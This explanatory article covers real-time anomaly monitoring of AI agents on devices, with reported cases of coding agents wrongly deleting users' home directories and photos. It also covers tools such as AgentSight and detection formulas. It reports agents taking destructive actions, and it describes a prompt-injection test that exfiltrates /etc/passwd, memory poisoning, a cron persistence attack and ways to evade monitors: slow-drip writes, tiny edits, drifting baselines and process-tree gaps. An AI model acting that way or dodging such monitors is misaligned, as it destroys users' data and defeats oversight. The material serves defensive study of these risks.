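# Real-time anomaly monitoring of AI behaviour on devices, and why it is not generally required by law

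## What does it mean to monitor an AI system's behaviour on a device?

Real-time anomaly monitoring of AI behaviour on devices means recording what an AI system does while it runs on a laptop, phone, car or other device, comparing that record with normal behaviour, and raising an alarm or stopping the system when the two differ too much. Engineers monitored ordinary software long before they monitored AI. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a survey by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) for the US standards agency NIST, traces software monitoring to the late 2000s, when software teams were settling on automated quality checks throughout a program's life. Machine learning teams later built similar tools for their models, but the survey adds that these older tools cover only a small part of what more advanced AI systems need.

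One reason to monitor AI systems on a device is that many now take actions as well as answer questions. An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses and carries out steps, such as opening files, running commands and operating other programs. When an agent goes wrong, it may competently do the wrong thing with the user's own permissions, without crashing or showing an error. Some laws require makers of some products to keep records or review performance after sale, but no general law requires anyone to watch for abnormal behaviour as it happens.

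### A deleted home directory

On 10 July 2026, a coding agent deleted most of the files in the home directory of a Mac belonging to Matt Shumer, an AI investor. The agent was OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model released the day before. According to *Incident 1671* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms, the agent was doing a clean-up task when one of its sub-agents (a helper instance, here with a reviewing role) got the value of `$HOME` wrong and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. `$HOME` is shorthand for the user's personal folder, and `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it without moving anything to the Trash. Shumer stopped the process partway through. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that he acknowledged giving the agent full access to the machine.

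The details come from Shumer's own posts and screenshots, but OpenAI has confirmed the pattern. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team. After looking into "a handful of reports", Sottiaux wrote that the deletions most commonly happened when users ran Codex with full access, without a sandbox (a confined space that limits what a program can touch) and without a checking feature called auto-review. The model would try to point `$HOME` to a temporary folder and then delete the real home folder by mistake.

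A monitor that read commands before the machine ran them would have had enough evidence to flag this one before any file was lost, because it named an entire home directory as the thing to delete, and hardly any clean-up job calls for that. A monitor could also have noticed the problem in the first seconds of the deletion, as files began to vanish from folders unrelated to the task. It is less clear how long that second chance lasted. *OpenAI: KI löscht eigenmächtig Nutzerdaten*, on the Swiss site persoenlich.com, puts the loss within a little over an hour, by Shumer's account, though that figure may include time in which the agent was still doing useful work.

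OpenAI calls such deletions extremely rare and says they should not happen even in the unprotected mode, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. But in the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document that accompanies the model, OpenAI had already reported that the model went beyond what users intended in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 of its internal Codex tasks, the newer GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, which still leaves some misaligned behaviour for a monitor to catch.

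### Where the model runs, and who can see what

Shumer's files were on his own computer, but the model that generated the destructive command ran on OpenAI's computers. Where the files and the model are located matters a great deal for monitoring, and it differs across three arrangements.

On-device AI, in the strict sense, is a model that runs wholly on the user's own hardware, whether the user downloaded it or it came with the phone or operating system. The developer receives no information about the model's behaviour unless someone has built the application to send it, for example in crash reports or usage counts. A company that publishes a model for free download may not even know which machines run it. The prompts, the answers, the files that the model's program opens, and the model's internal values as it runs are all on the device, so anyone monitoring the system must do so there or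 have the device send them data.

Codex on Shumer's Mac was a local agent that called a remote model. (A "local agent" is any AI program that acts through a device's files, command line or apps, wherever its model runs.) Each request to the server contains the user's instructions and any file contents the agent includes. The model replies with the next command, and the agent sends back the command's output. If the model issued the command in the form the AI Incident Database records, OpenAI's servers handled `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox` before the Mac did, and a check on the server could in principle have stopped it.

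The servers do not receive the effects, though, except as the agent reports them. Another case shows how wide that gap can be. A developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of his project for testing. The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to a location elsewhere on the disk, in this case to his live working files. As TechRadar's *I broke something* tells it, the clean-up followed those pointers and deleted the real documents. The agent had written a script for the job, and the script even contained a safeguard for linked folders, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*. The safeguard covered the junctions themselves and missed the folders nested below them. Someone reading the script on a server would have found what looked like careful code. Only on the disk was it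 plain whose files were disappearing. (The story rests on the developer's own post on Reddit, since deleted.)

In the remaining arrangement, the AI is a component of a product such as a car or a medical device. A driver-assistance system turns camera images into steering or braking instructions, and a diagnostic device turns a scan into a finding. Depending on the product's design, the manufacturer's servers may receive a continuous feed, a summary when the product next connects, a short recording around a crash, or nothing. The raw sensor data, the model's output at each instant and any correction the driver or doctor then makes all exist first on the product, and often only there. In a car, there may be no file deletions or typed commands to check, so a monitor has to judge whether an output makes sense given the input and the physical situation.

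### Telemetry, baselines and thresholds

A monitor here means software or hardware, separate from the AI system, that records and judges what the system does. The separation is important because an agent that has misread its task is badly placed to notice the mistake. The stream of recorded events the monitor uses is called telemetry. For a coding agent, this might be a timestamped list of commands, opened files and network connections.

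The monitor compares the stream with a baseline, which is a record or a statistical model of normal behaviour. A simple baseline for the mirror job would have been its expected size. The job called for about 7,300 of the deletions. The threshold is the amount of departure from the baseline that the monitor tolerates, and an anomaly is behaviour that exceeds it. A threshold of 10,000 deletions would have left a fair margin for this job. The script removed 55,550 files, so it would have crossed that threshold before most of the damage was done.

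The extent of the damage would then depend on how quickly the script was stopped. In this field, "real time" means soon enough to stop or limit the action, not within a fixed number of seconds. According to TechRadar, the whole deletion took 103 seconds, or about 540 files per second. At an even pace, the script would have reached the threshold of 10,000 after about 19 seconds. If the monitor had then messaged the developer, and he had taken one minute to read the message and stop the script, roughly 42,000 files would have been gone. An alarm that relies on a person to act would therefore have been little use here. The monitor would have had to halt the script itself or apply a stricter rule, such as blocking any deletion whose true location lay outside the mirror, which would have been triggered by the first live file.

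Another way to gain time is to make the action reversible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them and lets the agent return to earlier snapshots. In 8 of the 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, the agent corrected its own mistake, and in all 11 the effects stayed in the staging area, where the user could review them. An alarm that comes ten minutes late may therefore still be in time. This works for files, but not for an email that has left the machine or a car that has already braked.

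### Unusual is not the same as harmful

A monitor of this kind detects departures from normal behaviour, which can be harmless, though people often assume that it detects harm. Even if the mirror job had gone perfectly, it would have deleted thousands of files within seconds, which is very strange behaviour on most computers on most days. An agent's first day on a new project, or a user's decision to reorganise ten years of documents, would also be anomalous without being a problem.

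The opposite error, missing real harm, is worse because nobody hears about it until later. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork to tidy his wife's desktop. The agent asked for permission to delete temporary Office files, and he granted it. By his account in The Indian Express' *I nearly had a heart attack*, the agent then tried to rename a folder and instead deleted it, along with 15 years of family photographs. iCloud synchronised the deletion, but Apple keeps deleted iCloud files for 30 days, and he was able to start retrieving them. The sequence of commands looked unremarkable, because the user had asked for a tidy-up and had just approved a deletion. A monitor that counted individual files might have reacted, since the folder held tens of thousands. But counting files would not reveal other kinds of harm. For example, an agent that attaches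 the wrong confidential document to an email produces the same telemetry as one that attaches the right document.

A baseline is only as good as the definition of "normal" behind it, and normal behaviour is hard to define precisely for an assistant meant to do whatever the user asks next.

### Keeping a log, reviewing after sale, detecting as it happens

Discussions of AI monitoring, and laws about it, use the same few words for activities that protect people at different times.

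Logging means keeping a record. In December 2025 Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac, and Willison (2025) preserved the explanation Claude gave after reading the user's log. The command had been `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are plausible project folders, but the last, `~/`, is the home directory. The log accurately recorded the cause, but nobody had read it in time. Logs can still help after the damage is done. When Claude wiped the 700 GB home directory of developer Sebastien Guillemot, he stopped the process too late but later recovered most of his data using session logs and other sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

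Post-market monitoring means that the provider collects and reviews information on how a product performs after sale. The term comes from product regulation, but it also describes OpenAI's response to the July deletions. The company gathered user reports and worked out which settings they had in common. It then announced changes, which Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* lists: a revised developer message (standing instructions to the model), a push towards safer permission settings, and extra safeguards in the software around the model. These changes help later users but could not help Shumer, whose loss was among those publicly reported beforehand.

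Real-time detection is the only one of these activities that could have saved his files. Codex already had a feature for this, auto-review, which Sottiaux says "checks for these kinds of high risk actions and rejects them". It was mostly switched off in the cases OpenAI investigated. Sottiaux's description includes no measured catch rate, so it doesn't show that auto-review would have stopped every deletion. But auto-review does check actions at the right point, after the model decides on them and before they are executed.

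### NIST's definition and its six categories

Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" much more broadly. They define post-deployment monitoring as any type of measurement of an AI system, and of the components it directly interacts with, from the moment the system enters at least partial working operation. The measurement need not be continuous, and it includes tracking, evaluation and plain data collection. By this definition, a company that surveys its customers once a year about the quality of a chatbot's answers is monitoring a deployed AI system, even if the devices on which the chatbot runs are not observed at all.

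NIST sorted the field into six categories, drawing on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. The last column of the table below follows from the category definitions; NIST does not rate the categories by their use on devices.

| NIST category | What it measures | What anomaly detection on a device contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | A great deal; the deleted home directories belong here |
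| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Something: stalls, crashes and overload on the device itself |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including output quality and transparency | Little |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | A great deal, when an attack changes what the system does |
| Compliance | Whether the system adheres to laws, standards and guidelines | Indirect: records that a reviewer can use |
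| Large-scale impacts | Properties with wide effects on society | Almost nothing, since one device shows only its own events |

Functionality and security are thus the two categories that matter most here, and they are hard to distinguish on a device. Rao and colleagues accept that their categories overlap. Shumer's agent made a mistake, but an attacker could have caused the same command and the same burst of deletions by hiding an instruction in a document that the agent read. The monitor's telemetry might not have distinguished the two cases. The difference does not matter for stopping the deletion, but it matters directly afterwards, when someone has to decide whether to correct a setting or treat the machine as compromised. One workshop participant told NIST that it is often unclear what the plan is once a monitor has found an anomaly.

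## What can a monitor on the device observe?

No single record on a device covers everything an AI agent does. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) traces the kind of request in which a user asks a coding agent to change a project and the agent has to find out why a test fails. The main agent hands the diagnosis to a sub-agent, which calls a shell tool (used to run typed commands). The shell starts another program, which reads source files, writes a report and contacts a server. The agent's own software records the steps up to the tool call, and the operating system records what happens from the moment the shell starts.

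### Six layers of evidence

The table below is ordered from the user's request down to the processor. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file. A process is a running program, and a process tree shows which processes started which others.

| Layer | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | What the user asked, what the model read and how it replied | Whether anything happened as a result |
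| Tool calls in the agent's own trace | Which tool the agent called, with which arguments, and what came back | What the tool did internally, such as starting further programs |
| System calls and process trees | Which programs ran, and what they asked of the operating system | The reason, and sometimes which of several agents was responsible |
| File changes | Which files appeared, changed or vanished | Whether anyone wanted the change, and in some records which program made it |
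| Network connections | Which server a program contacted, and when | The encrypted content, and whatever the server did next |
| Processor counters | How hard the processor is working | What the work is for |

Processor counters reveal the least about what a program is doing. A chip can count the instructions it executes and the times it has to fetch data from slower memory, and a monitor can use these counts to detect an unusually heavy load. But mining cryptocurrency and compiling a large project can produce similar loads, so the counters are better for prompting a closer check than for identifying the cause.

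For the other layers, what a monitor can observe depends heavily on how it collects events. A simple monitor takes a snapshot of the running programs at intervals. This works on almost any system but misses any program that starts and finishes between two snapshots. Wong and Chen measured this on Linux by launching short-lived programs 30 times at each setting. With a snapshot every 20 milliseconds, their collector caught 18 of 30 programs that ran for about 16 milliseconds. With a snapshot every half second, it caught none of these and only 13 of 30 that ran for about a quarter of a second. A command that deletes a single file can easily finish in less than a quarter of a second.

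This kind of collection also made test jobs take between 62% and 409% longer. The jobs did little except write files and start programs, so the percentage slowdown would be smaller for jobs that also spend time waiting for a model. The 409% figure came from a job that normally takes under a tenth of a second.

Some file-notification services report that a file changed without identifying the program that changed it. To establish which program had done what to an agent's files, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, combined five Linux sources: two file-notification services, the audit log, a set of probes in the kernel (the core of the operating system), and a capture tool that helps match each open file to its path. They tested four operations (writing, renaming, deleting and changing permissions) on four kinds of file, and the combined record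 contained all 16 cases. On Linux, at least, a monitor can get a nearly complete record of file changes if it runs several collectors at once.

### The gap between intent and action

The agent's trace records the commands that the model asked for, while the operating system records the programs that ran. Researchers call the difference between the model's intent and the system's actions the semantic gap, and it causes problems for a monitor that reads either record alone.

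A command in the trace doesn't prove that it ran, or that it did what its text suggests. When the clean-up script followed linked folders into live files, for instance, only the operating system's record would have shown where it deleted files. But that record doesn't show why the agent acted. It may record that a shell wrote to a file, and the entry looks much the same whether the agent was saving an analysis or planting a backdoor from a poisoned web page.

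The obvious remedy is to join the records, but it is easy to join them wrongly. Timestamps alone are not enough when several agents work at the same time. For each command *s* that an agent declares, Wong and Chen's tool collects the set K(*s*) of processes that could be that command, judging by program name and arguments and searching for three seconds at most. It then applies a strict rule:

φ(*s*) = *r* if K(*s*) = {*r*}; otherwise no link.

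The tool links a command to a process only if it finds exactly one candidate. If two agents start the same program in the same second, it links the command to neither, because blaming the wrong agent can do more damage than reporting "unknown". The rule can still fail. When Wong and Chen removed the true process from the record and left a single look-alike, the tool could link the command to the look-alike. A snapshot collector that misses short-lived programs creates the same situation.

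Even a correct link doesn't show whether the action was legitimate. Many agents keep a memory file, which they update when they learn something about the user. If an attacker hides a false claim in a web page, the agent may copy it into that file using its normal permissions. Chen and colleagues use π(*x*) for the information a monitor receives about an operation *x*, such as the program, the file, and the type and size of the change. If an attacker's write *a* and a legitimate write *l* produce the same input, so that π(*a*) = π(*l*), a monitor that relies only on this input has to treat them alike. Some attacks overlap with normal work in this way, and to detect them the monitor needs different information, such as the content of the write or the request that led to it.

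*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling what agents do, treats a monitor in the kernel as a backstop for one that has the context of the session, because system calls alone don't show whether an action fits what the user wanted. The kernel monitor can still enforce fixed bans on addresses, file paths and types of call.

### AgentSight, step by step

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Linux tool designed to capture both an agent's intent and its actions from outside the agent, without changing its code or relying on its logs. The tool uses eBPF, a facility for running small programs inside the kernel. An administrator attaches an eBPF program to a chosen point in the kernel or in an application, and it runs every time execution reaches that point. Unlike a snapshot, it doesn't miss a process just because it finishes quickly.

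Code in the kernel can bring down the whole machine, so Linux checks each eBPF program with a verifier before loading it. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the verifier rejects any program unless it can establish, among other things, that the program's control flow is bounded and its memory accesses are valid. These checks limit what a faulty monitor can do, but they don't protect against an attacker who already controls the kernel.

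AgentSight uses its probes as follows.

A monitor on the device can read the messages between an agent and a remote model, even though encryption hides them from anyone tapping the network. The agent passes its messages to an encryption library as plain text, and gets the model's replies back from the same library in readable form. AgentSight attaches probes to the two library functions involved, `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, copies the text there, and reassembles replies that arrive in pieces.

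To build the process tree, other probes record each new process and certain system calls, including those that open files, start programs and make network connections. A filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent or its descendants, because the rest of the computer's activity would otherwise swamp the record.

**Matching replies to actions.** AgentSight uses three clues to connect its stream of text with its stream of events. It checks whether the process that acted descends from the agent's process, whether the action falls within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model's reply, and whether a file name, web address or command in the reply appears again in a system call. For example, all three clues support a link if the reply contains an unusual web address and a descendant of the agent contacts that address 200 milliseconds later. Zheng and colleagues say that the clues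 together establish cause "definitively", but they give no rule for cases in which the clues conflict. Wong and Chen's look-alike test is also a reason to treat these links as good guesses.

AgentSight puts the joined trace into a prompt that instructs a second language model to act as a security analyst. This model returns an explanation and a confidence score. The analysis runs separately while the agent keeps working.

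Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on an indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent will read. They told a coding agent to download and build a software project whose README file directed the agent to a web page. A hidden prompt on that page presented an extra command as a necessary build step. The agent ran the command, which read `/etc/passwd`, the file that lists a Linux machine's user accounts, and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events, from the page visit to the file transfer, and merged them into 37. The second model gave the trace a high attack score because the agent's actions made no sense for someone building that project.

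This test illustrates the value of the joined record. The instruction to build a project isn't suspicious alone, and neither is a program reading `/etc/passwd`, which ordinary programs do all the time. As Zheng and colleagues describe the test, though, AgentSight explained the attack but didn't stop it, because the trace given to the second model already included the theft.

In another test, a research agent kept calling a search tool with the wrong arguments and getting the same error. AgentSight flagged the unusual consumption, and the second model identified the repeated tool error as the cause. Zheng and colleagues also monitored six coding agents working together on one of their own projects. The joined trace of 3,153 events showed agents delaying each other because they needed the same locked files.

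AgentSight slowed agents so little that a user would be unlikely to notice. On three tasks, with three runs each, it added 3.4% to the time an agent took to study a code repository, 4.9% to the time it took to write code, and 0.4% to the time it took to compile a repository. The paper's headline figure of "less than 3%" is the average of these, 2.9%. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a rival tool, later reported slowdowns of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% for AgentSight on similar tasks over five runs, which also average 2.9%. The figures for single tasks differed considerably between the two papers, as one would expect when an agent may take a different number of steps each time.

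Zheng and colleagues report only case studies of AgentSight. They didn't run it on a large number of harmless sessions and count the false alarms, so it has no measured false positive rate. They also don't report how many attacks it would miss. These two figures would matter most to anyone thinking of relying on AgentSight, because it leaves the final judgement to a language model.

### Actions outside the process tree

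AgentSight's filter keeps the record manageable by discarding everything outside the agent's process tree, but an attacker can exploit this. Bao and colleagues describe an agent that, at an attacker's request, writes a script and adds it to cron, the Linux service that runs jobs on a schedule. An hour later, cron runs the script, which opens a connection that gives the attacker control of a command line. The filter drops these events because cron isn't a descendant of the agent. The half-second matching window has also closed by then.

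AgentLoupe handles this by labelling everything the agent touches. When the agent writes a file, the tool marks the file with the number of the model conversation that led to the write. Any program that later opens or executes the file takes on the same label, regardless of which process started it. In Bao and colleagues' test of the cron attack, AgentLoupe used these labels to trace the attacker's connection back to the original request. The tool slowed their three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%.

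Cui and colleagues' Agent-Warden also passes labels between processes and files, but it doesn't read the model traffic. It can therefore show that an agent's file influenced a later program, but not what the agent had been asked to do. Its overhead was 0.2% to 3.5%.

A label can spread over time until it connects an agent to programs that have little to do with it. The agent may write hundreds of files in a day, and other programs read those files and write more. Agent-Warden deliberately labels too much rather than too little, so when a child process ends, its parent takes over the label whether or not any data passed between them. AgentLoupe limits the spread by starting a new label with each independent prompt, but Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how many of its links are false or how many true links it misses.

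### Linux, macOS, Windows and phones

AgentSight and its successors all do their live tracing on Linux, where an outside monitor can see the most. Anyone with administrator rights can load eBPF programs there without permission from the maker of the operating system or the agent. According to the tool's later documentation, eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, Claude Code and programs based on Node.js carry their own copy of the encryption library inside the application, so AgentSight still has to find the right functions in each one. On Windows and macOS, it instead reads the session files that agents write about themselves. On a Mac like Shumer's, the tool would therefore have depended on the agent's own record of its commands, which is what an independent monitor is meant to check.

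macOS has an interface of its own for monitors. A program that uses it can either receive notice of events after they happen or decide in advance whether to allow them, as Apple's *Endpoint Security* describes. The range is wide: WithSecure's *ESFang* counted 89 types of event at the time of its tests, including program starts, file access and memory operations. The power to refuse is especially useful here, because a monitor could have blocked the `rm` command on Shumer's Mac before it started. But the interface covers system events and doesn't supply the agent's conversation with the model. It also has strict conditions. The example code in Apple's *Client* checks for three: an entitlement (a special permission from Apple), administrator rights and the user's approval.

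Apple relaxed these conditions in macOS 27 for monitors with a narrower scope. A new function, *es_new_descendants_client(_:_:)*, lets a program monitor only the processes that descend from it. It needs neither administrator rights nor the same approval from the user, because the program cannot see anyone else's activity. In the Apple developer forum thread *Is there some tutorial for the new `es_new_descendants_client` function?*, Apple engineer Kevin Elliott said that the most obvious use was "constraining AI agents". A colleague added that developers could use it to ask the user before an agent's action goes ahead. The function makes it much easier for an ordinary app to supervise an agent that it launches. Like AgentSight, however, it misses any job that the agent leaves for a system service to run later, because that job does not descend from the program.

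On Windows, a security product can follow file activity by installing a minifilter, a driver that receives file operations in the kernel, as Elastic's *macOS Windows what kernels tell you about security events part 2* explains. Windows also has a general event feed, Event Tracing for Windows, which WithSecure compares to the macOS interface. Microsoft has been working to move other companies' security products out of the kernel, where a faulty driver can crash the computer. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview of a platform on which selected security vendors could build products that run like ordinary apps. A monitor built this way would depend on the events Microsoft chooses to pass on.

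Phones are far more closed than desktop and laptop computers. Android and iOS run each app in its own sandbox, and an app normally cannot read another app's private files or trace its system calls. Android uses the Linux kernel but doesn't let ordinary apps load eBPF programs, and Apple offers outside developers no iPhone equivalent of the Mac's Endpoint Security. With the user's permission, an app can act as a VPN and receive the phone's network traffic, but most of the content will be encrypted. The isolation that stops a malicious app from spying on a banking app also stops a safety monitor from watching an AI assistant. The assistant's developer can log what happens inside the app, but on a normal phone only the maker of the operating system or the phone can give a monitor the access it needs to follow the assistant across apps and trace its system calls.

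### When the model runs on the device

AgentSight gets its record of intent from the encrypted traffic between the agent and a remote model. If the model runs on the device, there may be no such traffic. Many local set-ups run the model in a separate program and connect it to the agent within the machine. This connection usually carries plain text, so probes on the encryption library capture nothing. A monitor could copy the text from the connection if its builder has planned for that. In other apps, the model runs in the same process as the rest of the app, so there is no connection to read.

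Wong and Chen tested the easier arrangement. They ran a group of agents on Linux with a small model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, served by Ollama, a program for running models locally. The model answered all four requests. An adapter in the agent software recorded the conversation, a separate collector recorded the main process and its connection to Ollama, and the tool joined the two records into one graph. This single run shows that the method can work with a local model, but it relied on the adapter to report the prompts. A compromised agent or a badly written app might not report them properly.

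The operating system's record loses less when the model moves onto the device. A local agent still has to use system calls to open files, start programs and contact servers, and a monitor can record these calls wherever the model runs. The monitor can also measure a local model's memory use and processor load, because the model runs as a process on the device, whereas a remote model's processes are on the provider's machines and out of reach. Someone with enough access could even read the local model's internal values, which a later section discusses.

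An AI feature that takes no actions of its own, such as one that summarises messages or labels photographs, leaves few clues in the record of system calls, as does a car's driver-assistance system. The calls look almost the same whether a summary is right or wrong, so a monitor has to examine the input, the output and the model itself.

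## How does a detector decide that behaviour is abnormal?

Suppose an agent adds 700 bytes to its memory file. A monitor records the write, the program that made it and the time, and a detector has to decide whether to raise an alarm. Detectors range from a rule that an engineer can write in a minute to a language model that reads the whole session. Two detectors can classify the same write differently because they compare it with different things.

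### Fixed rules and file comparisons

A fixed rule raises an alarm whenever an event meets a condition written by an expert. No part of the rule is learned from the device. Falco, an open-source security tool for Linux, applies such rules to system calls. In their study of attacks on agents' own files, Chen and colleagues gave Falco a rule that flags any change that an agent, or a program it has started, makes to the agent's memory, instructions or configuration. This rule can catch a poisoned memory, but it also flags the agent's harmless notes.

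Rules work best against actions that are almost never right, such as deleting a whole home directory. They work badly when they were written for a different kind of program. A web server that starts a shell may well be under attack, but a coding agent starts shells routinely. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Falco's default rules, which suit servers, on recorded agent sessions. The rules did little better than chance at identifying the harmful sessions.

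*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) argues that some rules for finding unapproved AI agents on office computers cannot work, however carefully they are written. A monitor that sees only processes and connections can recognise an agent only as a program that talks to a remote service and runs commands. That description also fits `npm install`, which downloads and sets up code packages. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program talking to a service that isn't AI. On their small test bench, two rules of this type flagged every twin. Their own detector avoided the mistake by identifying the service at the other end of the connection.

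File-integrity comparison checks the state of files instead of events. The detector's only reference is a snapshot of chosen files, taken when someone trusts them, and it later checks whether anything has changed. Chen and colleagues used a tool called AIDE, which records each file's permissions, owner, size and timestamps, along with a hash (a short code computed from the contents, which changes if even one byte does). The detector flags any change to the properties it records, so it also flags every legitimate update as an attack. It therefore works well for files that should never change, such as the monitor's own program, but poorly for a memory file. It is also slow, because it detects changes only at the next comparison.

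### A score for each write

A statistical detector tolerates ordinary changes and reacts to those of unusual size or timing. Chen and colleagues built one for agents' own files. From harmless sessions, it learns the mean and the standard deviation (a measure of how far values usually lie from the mean) of two quantities, separately for each group of files and each type of operation. One quantity is *s*, the change in the file's size in bytes. The other is *q*, the logarithm of the time since the last write of the same kind, which stops a few very long gaps from dominating the average. For each new write, the detector computes:

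score = max( |*s* − μₛ| / σₛ , |*q* − μₜ| / σₜ )

Here μₛ and σₛ are the mean and standard deviation of the size change, and μₜ and σₜ are those of the log time. Each fraction gives the number of standard deviations between the new write and the average. The detector raises an alarm if the larger fraction is 2 or more.

In an invented example, writes to the memory file add 400 bytes on average, with a standard deviation of 120. A new write adds 700 bytes, so its size term is (700 − 400) / 120 = 2.5. The typical gap between writes is ten minutes, which makes μₜ about 6.4 (the natural logarithm of 600 seconds), and σₜ is 0.8. If the new write comes 20 minutes after the last one, *q* is about 7.1 and the timing term is about 0.9. The score is therefore 2.5, and the detector raises an alarm, although the agent may only have written a longer note than usual.

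Now suppose an attacker tricks the agent into saving an instruction to copy all future invoices to an outside address. The text adds 430 bytes and arrives 12 minutes after the last write. Its size term is 30 / 120 = 0.25 and its timing term is about 0.2, so the harmful write scores 0.25, a tenth of the harmless write's score. The formula doesn't measure what the text means. Chen and colleagues also point to attacks that change four bytes or fewer. Changing `false` to `true` in a settings file makes the file one byte shorter, which looks ordinary if the agent often makes small edits there.

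The formula needs some adjustments to work on real data. If every write in the training data had the same size, the standard deviation would be zero and any difference would produce an infinite score. Chen and colleagues therefore set a minimum for σₛ of one byte or a tenth of the mean, whichever is larger. They also give an infinite score to any write to a group of files with no baseline, so an agent triggers an alarm the first time it writes to a new kind of file, even if it has a good reason to.

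The threshold of 2 is a compromise. If sizes followed a bell curve, just under 5% of harmless writes would reach it on size alone, so an agent making 40 writes a day would cause about two false alarms daily. A threshold of 3 would reduce this to about one every nine days, but the detector would then not flag the 700-byte write either.

### Changes too slow for the score

Because the score judges each write separately, an attacker can stay below the threshold by spreading a change over many writes. Chen and colleagues call this a "slow-drip" attack, though they didn't test one. The standard remedy is the cumulative sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It keeps a running total of small departures:

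*C*ₙ = max( 0 , *C*ₙ₋₁ + *z*ₙ − *k* )

The total *C* starts at zero. For each write, *z*ₙ is the size term from the score with its sign kept, so it is positive for a write larger than average and negative for a smaller one. The test subtracts a small allowance *k* each time so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. The detector raises an alarm when *C* exceeds a limit *h*. A second total can track writes that are smaller than average.

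The run below uses the same mean of 400 bytes and standard deviation of 120, with *k* set to 0.5 and *h* to 4. The numbers are again invented, and the attack starts at the third write.

| Write | Bytes added | *z* | Running total *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 376 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 544 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 580 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 532 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 556 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 592 | 1.6 | 4.2 (alarm) |

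No write in the table has a size term of 2, so the score would have missed them all. The cumulative sum catches the attack at its fifth write.

An attacker who knows the settings can still avoid detection by keeping each write to 460 bytes or less. Such writes add nothing to the total because they are within half a standard deviation of the mean. To catch many tiny edits hidden among normal ones, the test would have to track something else, such as the number of writes per day. The total will also rise, just as it would during an attack, if the user starts a more complicated project and the agent's notes get longer.

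The test also needs a stable mean, but many products calculate their baseline from recent history. Help Net Security's *Scanner flags odd logins and API spikes without rescanning weeks of logs* (2026) describes a log-monitoring product whose customers choose a baseline period, such as the previous 30 days. If that period moves forward every day, a patient attacker's writes gradually become part of the baseline.

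### Sequences of calls and graphs of events

Another kind of detector looks at the order of the system calls around a write and ignores its size. King and colleagues trace this idea to work by Forrest and colleagues on Unix programs in 1996. Chen and colleagues tested a version called STIDE. During training, it stores every sequence of six consecutive calls in the record of a program's normal runs. Later, it raises an alarm if it detects a sequence that it hasn't stored.

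STIDE can catch a program that starts doing a new kind of thing. For example, if a program has only read and saved files, opening a network connection straight after reading a file will produce a new sequence of calls. But STIDE ignores the calls' arguments, so reading a shopping list looks the same as reading a list of passwords. It would also miss the instruction about invoices if the agent saved it in the usual way. Anything new can cause a false alarm, including a software update or the first use of a feature. In Chen and colleagues' tests, STIDE flagged nearly every harmless session.

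A provenance graph covers more than one program. It has a node for each process, file and network connection, and a link wherever one acted on another, such as when a process read a file. The detector learns what these graphs look like during normal work. According to *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026), some detectors then give an anomaly score to a whole graph or a snapshot of it, while others pick out individual nodes that don't fit. Chen and colleagues tested UNICORN, which scores whole graphs, and set it to raise an alarm at three standard deviations from normal.

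Graph detectors are good at catching attacks in which each step is ordinary but the path as a whole is unusual. The theft in AgentSight's prompt-injection test followed such a path, which a graph detector can flag even if it has seen each program and file before. But the detector will also flag a harmless new path, such as the first time a user asks the agent to email a report, and it still can't distinguish a poisoned memory from a useful one.

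A monitor can build a similar graph without access to the kernel. *TraceAegis* (2025) uses only the order, inputs and outputs of the agent's tool calls, because a company that deploys an agent often can't see its full prompts or reasoning. This approach would help on a closed device, but it would cover only what the agent's own trace records.

### Classifiers and language models

The statistical, sequence and graph detectors learn only from normal behaviour. A trained classifier learns from sessions labelled harmful or harmless, and finds the combination of features that best separates them. It measures how closely a session resembles past attacks, not how unusual it is, so it can flag everyday behaviour or pass behaviour that has never occurred before.

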